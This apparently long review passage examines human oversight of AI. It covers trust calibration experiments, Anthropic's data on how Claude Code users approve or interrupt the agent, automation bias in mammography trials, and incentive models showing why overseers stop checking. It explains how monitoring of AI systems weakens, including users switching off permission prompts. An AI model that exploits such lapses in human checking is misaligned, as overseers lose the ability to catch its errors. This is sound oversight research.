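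Researchers have used these measures to test whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. *Explain To Decide* reports that Schemmer's group found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed the important features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from under 1% to about 33% for the gain and from 1% to about 25% for the loss.

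*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a newer experiment with a similar result. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, people followed the advice slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, which improves decisions overall as long as most of the advice is right. In signal detection terms, these explanations seem to shift the criterion towards acceptance and leave d′ about the same.

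### How trust forms and changes

An overseer's trust can match a system's reliability only if they have some way to learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn this from a few conversations with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

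Over the first four discussions, the adviser was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers recorded how many participants it persuaded. Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion in some versions but not in others.

| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
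|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Participants who learned the correct answers relied less on the worse advisers. Those who did not were about as likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong all four times as one that had been right every time.

Experiment 3 is the strongest of the four. The researchers had run the first two at different times, with a fifth question that participants knew little about, so participants lost almost nothing by changing sides. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly chose who would learn the answers. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Without feedback, 48% of those whose adviser had always been wrong still gave up their right answer. The gap between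 48% and 38% could be chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

In Experiment 2, participants without feedback rated the adviser that had always been right as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three equally often. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback resisted false arguments more than true ones in the first four discussions, but their resistance did not carry over to the fifth. They doubted individual answers without coming to distrust the adviser.

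Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a language model mostly starts high and then falls when people find errors. In Experiment 4, 83% of participants who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer, even though it had no track record yet. After four right answers the figure was 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. A comparison in which the model was equally likely to be right both times shows a larger rise, from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably adds some trust. A good record helped human advisers much less, with 51% of participants siding with a person who had always been right and 45% with one who had been right half the time.

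These conversations differ from oversight in that most of the participants were students, the discussions were short, and the model was trying to persuade them. A more important difference for overseers is that anyone who learns the answers will soon notice an adviser that is always wrong. A system that is right 98% of the time still has about a 13% chance of producing 100 correct outputs in a row. An overseer could therefore learn whether each of 100 outputs was correct and have no good way to tell this system from one that makes half as many errors.

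People also adjust their beliefs about an AI's accuracy slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. Participants updated their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, would require. Suppose someone's initial belief carries as much weight as ten past outputs, eight of them right, and they then see ten more, five of them right. Bayes' rule lowers their estimate from 80% to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Someone who moves half as far ends up at 72.5%.

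Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also carried over from task to task. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's started the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. This carryover is a failure of functional specificity, and it matters for general-purpose assistants because an assistant's good grammar is little evidence that it can plan a trip well. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted delegation better than their confidence in themselves did.

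Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a reliability score and a picture of what had influenced the prediction. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, and their trust did not come closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases. Only one of five ways of introducing the system helped. It warned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. The warning made people's ratings of individual predictions more accurate but did not reliably improve their overall trust in the system. Participants also gave nearly the same ratings for their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so researchers' distinctions between these may mean little to participants.

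At work, overseers often get feedback only on the errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the overseer catches four and never hears about the other six. They could reasonably conclude that the system is right 99.6% of the time. Checking less carefully makes the system seem more accurate, which gives the overseer less reason to check.

### Skilled delegation or drift

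Users of one coding agent relied on it differently as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

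Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the interruptions are a sign that people are still watching, perhaps with a better sense of when the agent needs them. Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-calibrated trust would look roughly like this, since people should intervene less as a system improves.

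The other reading is that people see few errors, stop looking, and turn off the prompts because nothing bad has happened. An outside report, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, gives the interruptions less weight and describes experienced users as not intervening "much more often". Experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns.

The rise in interruptions could also have little to do with vigilance. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, but a user who has turned off approvals has to interrupt it. Turns may also last longer when the agent never stops for approval, which leaves more time for an interruption. Anthropic does not report how turn length varies with users' experience.

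The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well, and only some interruptions show that a person noticed an error. By Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users may also be unrepresentative. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have liked autonomy from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before. Anthropic notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

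Data from Anthropic's public interface for developers, which covers agents built by other companies, fit calibrated trust less well. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where one would expect more errors. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither implies that the complex work needs less checking.

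Users report both deciding to check an AI's work less and drifting into it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their programming experiment. One said they checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several chose to check less when little was at stake, which is sensible. Others did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The same person could do either, depending on how busy they were.

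The interruption rate does not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, which matters most. Suppose 5 turns in 100 go badly wrong. A skilled user's nine interruptions might stop all five, while nine random interruptions would stop fewer than one on average. Both users would have the same 9% rate in the data. The February figures are therefore good evidence that people rely on the agent more as they use it, but weak evidence that they rely on it well. They also predate the automatic check that now replaces most approvals.

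### Confidence in one's own checking

Overseers also have to judge how well they have checked, because they stop checking when they feel they have done enough. That feeling can be misleading after a conversation with an AI. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the discussion to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

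Participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had the same problem when checking an agent's work. They were usually confident when they missed a silent defect. They fixed more of these defects in the second round, after seeing their first results, but their average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Participants' confidence also barely reflected the difficulty of the task. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a function for merging overlapping class times, and the group's average confidence was 4.08. In a billing task, 9 of 12 fixed the defect, but average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.50.

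Most participants did check. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop-off came between the first and second stages, where 23 attempts stopped at general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The general checks felt like verification, which may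 be why the participants who ran them were so confident.

In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant. A tool that writes more tests for the overseer would not have helped them much.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were informative only for comparing the same person's checks, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more. An organisation could not use them to rank its overseers, but it could ask each overseer what they had tested, which is harder to answer with a vague feeling that all is well.

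### Is calibration the right goal?

All these measures depend on someone being able to establish whether the system was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that often no one can, and that researchers have made trust calibration a general goal when it suits only some decisions.

Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about which path was shorter, and it deserved the hiker's trust on that question. But the hiker also needed to ask whether the shortest path was the best one, and whether to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

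Decision theory distinguishes small-world problems, where the possible situations and outcomes are known even if their probabilities are not, from large-world problems, where some of them are unknown and may be unknowable. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs three things that large-world problems lack. First, there must be a correct answer to compare the AI's answer with. Second, the standard must stay the same, but an AI can change what its user wants. Third, the options and goals must be fixed in advance, so the person decides only whether to trust the answer.

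They also point out that trusting an adviser is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, take small, reversible steps, or look for more information. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help at three levels: choosing between options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Calibration mainly concerns whether to delegate the choice.

One reply is that calibration only needs a better definition. Benk and Sokol discuss work by Guo and colleagues (2024), who measure reliance against a rational decision-maker with known costs and benefits, much as β sets the best criterion for flagging errors. Hullman and colleagues (2025) go further, suggesting that studies without a fully specified decision problem can describe what people do but cannot show whether they decided well. Benk and Sokol answer that this standard works only once someone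 has defined the problem, and that insisting on it would exclude the decisions that matter most.

The reply is stronger for overseers than this answer allows, because much of their work consists of questions with right answers. The code either subtracts refunds or does not, and a command either deletes the customer records or does not. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like these. They also do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they concede that it is difficult to judge a decision by its process, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. Their alternative is still a proposal, and it has no measure that an organisation could use to tell a good overseer from a poor one.

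Their objection is strongest in cases like the university that uses an AI tool to rank applicants. Nobody will ever find out how the rejected applicants would have done, and staff may disagree about what makes a good applicant, so the ranking as a whole has no error rate. An overseer who can only accept or reject the ranking cannot object that it uses the wrong criteria. The university could still measure calibration on the parts that can be checked, such as whether the tool read the grades correctly or ranked two identical applications differently, but it would need a separate way for the overseer to challenge the criteria.

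## Complacency and automation bias: accepting a wrong answer

An overseer whose trust matches a system's reliability can still accept a wrong answer, even when the evidence against it is on the screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on the two main ways this happens. Complacency is checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself.

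Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with an AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The radiologist is complacent if they glance at an unmarked scan for only five seconds because the tool has been right all week. They show automation bias if they study the scan, notice a faint shadow, and dismiss it because the tool did not mark it.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart from outside, since both end in the same error, such as a missed cancer. Parasuraman and Manzey see them as overlapping problems in which attention plays the central role. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they usually do for a developer running several agents. Experts were prone to both, and simple practice did not eliminate complacency.

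### Omission, commission and reasonable reliance

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

An error of omission is failing to notice or do something because the system raised no alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it detected only 33% of sepsis cases. A doctor who assumed that patients without an alert didn't have sepsis would have missed the other two-thirds.

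Accepting a wrong output is not always a sign of bias or complacency. The invoice overseer from the previous section might check all 100 foreign invoices and none of the 900 domestic ones, of which one is wrong. They will miss that error, but reading 900 invoices to find it could easily cost more than the error does. To call them complacent, we would have to show that they checked less than the error rate and the stakes justified, and the missed error alone does not show this. A correct outcome does not show that an overseer checked enough either, since someone who approves everything unread will usually be right if the system is good.

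The sepsis model is a harder case because doctors see its alerts one patient at a time and can't tell how many cases it misses overall. If their hospital had told them it was reliable, relying on it would have been reasonable, and the people who installed it without testing it independently would be responsible for the mistake.

### Watching without acting

People can accept errors even when they are looking, so making them look may not solve the problem. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this at the carmaker Volvo with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Drivers supervised a highly reliable driving system for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road.

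Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had the wrong expectations and did not understand that they had to act, even though they saw the object.

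The drivers may have been looking at the car while thinking about something else, and eye tracking can't rule this out. But an employer who checked only whether overseers had the right screen in view would have rated these drivers as attentive. The 28% is a rough figure because, with a sample of 76, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. It may also be too high for ordinary roads, since some drivers probably assumed that Volvo would not put them in real danger.

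### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for errors of commission by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, gives the size of each group of radiologists.

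| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

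Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. A lower error rate would greatly reduce the total harm. A 60-point drop in accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions lowers average accuracy by 18 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by only 0.6 points if 1% are. However, radiologists who almost never see a wrong suggestion may be even more likely to follow one.

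In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI marks.

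The AI had also marked something on 14 scans that were normal. Readers recalled fewer of these women for further tests when they used the AI, although following its suggestions would have meant recalling more. The median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan with three AI marks, which had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Or the AI may have made readers less willing to recall anyone, a stricter criterion in signal detection terms, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

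The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane sees this as the mechanism behind the readers' misses, writing in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the visual search "itself contracted". But a 6% fall in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before, unless the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer. It is at least as likely that some readers, like Volvo's drivers, looked at the problem and decided they didn't need to act.

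The tendency to accept wrong advice may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and the advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. Nicolas Spatola's opinion article on public administration, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that human expertise swayed people more than algorithmic expertise in his own experiments.

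Spatola also found that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. In a benefits office, this would make a system's first bad decision after months of good ones particularly hard to catch. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much this would matter for officials handling real cases.

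### The Swedish screening trial

A large randomised trial in Sweden found that AI made breast screening better, although the experiments above might suggest the opposite. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to be read either with AI support or, as is usual, by two radiologists without AI. The table combines their results with earlier counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and figures from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

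| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that came to light after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without it, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers with about 7 more false alarms. The signal detection measure d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so screening with AI was better at telling cancers from healthy tissue and did not just flag more cases. The fall in later cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers that had not spread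 into surrounding tissue.

The trial arranged the work differently from the experiments. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software hid its marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. The marks were also easier to check than Dratsch's suggested ratings, because they showed radiologists where to look instead of giving them the answer. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output, though nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

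Some of the gain may have come from deferring to the AI. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, radiologists in the trial were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Relying on the AI is justified in those cases if it judges them better than a radiologist does.

The trial does not show that automation bias disappeared. Radiologists could see the overall risk score throughout, so a low score may have reassured them about some cancers. The trial measured the net effect, which can be positive even if bias is strong. Suppose the AI misses a share m of cancers and readers detect those 32 percentage points less often with AI, as in Taib's study. If AI raises detection of the other cancers by g points, it helps overall when

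(1 − m) × g > m × 32

In Taib's test set the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), so g would have to exceed 17 points. If it missed 10%, a gain of 4 points would be enough.

Other arrangements have also worked. *AI-STREAM*, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review advises against averaging such trials because they addressed different questions. None of the trials tested the parts of its arrangement separately, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether hidden marks matter more than, say, a second reader for risky cases.

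### Warnings and training

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Volvo's instructions are one example, and there is newer evidence from medicine. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received unaltered advice from a language model, and the others received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the EU's AI Act asks for awareness of automation bias, but the trial makes it doubtful that awareness is enough protection.

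Specific warnings seem more promising than general ones, because they tell the overseer which cases to check. In the skin-lesion study described earlier, the only introduction that helped named a particular weakness of the system. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they know where the tool fails on their own patients. This takes little time, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on errors.

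Warnings against trusting AI can also go too far. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access may have scored lower than the model because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, although the trial did not test this. If they did, making them more suspicious would not have helped.

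### Explanations

As the previous section described, explanations tend to make people follow advice slightly more often, whether it is right or wrong. One reason is that a system explains whatever answer it gave, so a wrong answer comes with an argument in its favor.

Whether a convincing explanation is evidence for an answer depends on how often wrong answers come with one too:

odds that the answer is right = odds before reading the explanation × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

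Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the overseer's confidence in an answer from 90% to only about 91%. An overseer who feels much surer than that will accept more errors than before.

Effort also affects whether people accept a wrong answer, because judging whether an explanation sounds reasonable is easier than working out the answer. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. People may still defer to the system if checking its output is laborious.

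An explanation may also be inaccurate. Sánchez notes that many methods explain a prediction after it is made by approximating what the model did, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Pesapane warns that a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the AI, shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

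Users may well like explanations because they feel helpful, which makes them easy to introduce. An explanation is most likely to help the overseer catch errors if it points to something they can check quickly. For the billing code that ignored refunds, a list of sample charges and the resulting balances would be more useful than a paragraph on how the function works.

### Confidence scores

Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, according to RSNA. This could help them decide where to look, and the readers in Taib's study who dismissed low-scoring marks on a normal scan may have used the scores this way. But a score can't help users catch a finding the system has not detected. The software in that study did not mark regions that scored below 10, so readers saw no score for them.

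Lowering the threshold would show more marks, but reading would take longer. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on scans with no marks and 34 seconds on scans with four or more. Most of the Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year, and an extra 9 seconds on each of 5,000 scans adds up to 12.5 hours.

People can also misread scores. Pesapane points out that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. In the Swedish trial, a score of 10 out of 10 meant that a mammogram was in roughly the riskiest tenth. Even if all 420 cancers in the AI group had been in that tenth, only about 8% of the women in it would have had cancer. The trial used the score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so the benefit did not depend entirely on radiologists interpreting the number correctly.

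### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane calls forming one's own reading before seeing the AI's "the cheapest available protection" against being swayed by it. Some screening programmes have gone further. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

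*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. The radiologist reads each scan first. If they judge it normal but the AI considers it highly suspicious, the software shows the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider. This happened for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists rejected more than half of these alerts, so they were not simply giving in to the AI. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with AI. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

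The same software also tagged 59% of the AI group's scans as "normal" before the radiologist opened them. Radiologists found 20 cancers among these 154,891 scans. In the comparison group, where the AI made the same judgement but nobody saw it, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate they would have found about 36 among the tagged scans, so the tags may have led them to miss around 16. The counts are small, and the two sets of scans may have differed, but errors of omission would produce this pattern. Sixteen is still far fewer than the 204 cancers that followed accepted alerts, even though the other radiologist might have caught some of those.

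Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes as long as doing the work oneself, which is acceptable for a scan that takes half a minute but not for a day of programming. It may also make people cling to their first answer, which is another possible reason why the physicians with GPT-4 did no better. Before opening the agent's code, a developer could instead write down what a correct result must do, such as "a refund after an equal charge leaves a balance of zero". That takes a minute or two and gives them something independent to compare the code with.

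### Forced pauses

The German alert also forces a pause, because the radiologist has to decide again. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read scans that triggered it, compared with 30 for scans that the AI had not classified. If each of the 2,233 alerts added the 69-second difference, the total would be about 43 hours, or 0.6 seconds per woman screened.

A pause before every decision takes far more time. A 10-second wait on each of 500 approvals adds up to 83 minutes and gives the overseer no new information. Volvo's reminders show the risk that a system can make people look without getting them to judge what they see.

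Users' patience with alerts is harder to measure than the time alerts take. The German radiologists could return to their old software for any scan, and they used the AI-supported version for about 40% of readings. Eisemann and colleagues do not attribute this to the alerts, and there are many other possible reasons, such as habit. Users of coding agents are more clearly impatient, since many switch off permission prompts altogether and lose whatever protection the prompts gave. An agent could copy the German design by interrupting only when its result conflicts with an independent check, such as a test that the developer wrote beforehand.

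## Incentives: why a reasonable overseer stops checking

Users who switch off an agent's permission prompts are not necessarily careless or impatient, because some checks cost more than they save. A check is worth making if

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss this prevents, and k is the cost of checking.

Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $2,000 of damage. A developer who reads each command catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and reading takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents' worth of time. Each check saves the company an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $1.60, so the company wants the developer to read. But the developer may only suffer an unpleasant afternoon from the damage, which they would pay $200 to avoid. For them, each check saves an average of 16 cents and costs 50 cents, so it makes sense to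 approve without reading.

With these numbers, checking is worth it for the developer only when p is above about 0.31%, but for the company it is worth it down to about 0.031%. Between those values, the developer and the company disagree about whether to check, though neither has miscalculated. The value of checking to the company also depends on how well developers check. If they caught only 17% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did early in their sessions, each check would save the company 34 cents, less than the check costs.

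An overseer who finds an error may also have to fix it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI, includes the time spent redoing a task after catching a mistake. A reviewer who would need an hour to repair a fault, but would lose only half an hour if it surfaced months later, is better off not finding it. In the same model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker suddenly stop checking altogether. The developer above would stop reading after an update that lowered p from 0.32% to 0.30%. A workforce would probably change more gradually, because people value their time differently.

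### The human-AI contracting paradox

One remedy is to pay overseers for accurate results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying its use of AI, relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

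Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. It rests on these premises:

- The AI's output is wrong with probability p.
- The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and more effort costs them more.
- When the AI is wrong, the overseer finds and corrects the error with probability q(e). They never spoil a correct output.
- The employer cannot see the effort. Pay depends only on which final outputs are correct, and it cannot be negative.
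- The overseer knows p and the payment rule, and wants the most pay for the least effort.

The final output is then correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). This probability rises from 1 − p with no effort to 1 with full effort, so effort can raise accuracy by at most p. When p is tiny, pay based on accuracy hardly depends on effort.

The simplest example sets q(e) = e and the cost of effort at e²/2. An overseer who earns R for each correct output expects to gain

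R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

per output. A little more effort adds pay at the rate pR and cost at the rate e, so they stop at e = pR. This is what it takes to keep e at 0.5, so that the overseer catches half of the errors:

| AI error rate (p) | Pay per correct output (R) | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | about 1,000,000 |

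The effort costs the overseer 0.125 per output in every row, but at an error rate of 1% the employer pays about 400 times that.

If the employer leaves R unchanged, a more reliable AI can lead to worse results. With R at 8 and an error rate of 10%, the overseer catches 80% of the errors, and 2% of the final outputs are wrong. If the error rate falls to 6%, the overseer catches only 48% of the errors, and 3.1% of the final outputs are wrong. A firm might therefore prefer the less reliable system.

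Random spot checks do not solve the problem. An employer who inspects one output in 20, and pays only for those, cuts the expected reward for effort to a twentieth and has to make R 20 times as large to compensate.

Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about such payments. The first covers risk-neutral overseers whose pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs. To sustain any given effort, their expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, so an AI with a tenth of the errors requires at least ten times the pay. The second covers every rule under which more correct outputs never reduce pay, including bonuses for reaching a target. Pay must still grow without limit as p falls, but possibly only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, in which case each tenfold fall in the error rate would add a fixed amount to the pay.

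### Clean batches and fines

The theorem about all payment rules assumes that a single rule must sustain the effort at every value of p. An employer who knows p can do better. With an error rate of 1%, they could pay 82 for each batch of 100 outputs that contains no errors and nothing for other batches. The overseer would again choose e = 0.5, because missing one error would lose them the pay for the whole batch. Expected pay is about 50 per batch, whereas paying for each correct output costs about 50 per output. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, batches of 1,000 would work equally well.

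The overseer might not like this arrangement, since even at that effort 39% of the batches would contain an error and earn them nothing. The employer also has to learn whether any of the 100 outputs was wrong. This is feasible where errors eventually come to light, as when customers complain about wrong charges, but not where nobody would notice them.

The rule against negative pay matters too, because without it the employer could fine the overseer 50 for each wrong output. This would motivate the overseer as much as a reward of 50 for each correct one, but the fines would average only 0.25 per output. The overseer would take the job for a wage of just over 0.375 per output, which covers the expected fines and the effort. However, one fine would take away the wages from about 133 outputs, and few people would accept that. The threat of dismissal may motivate the overseer in a similar way,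 at little cost to the employer.

### Paying for seeded errors

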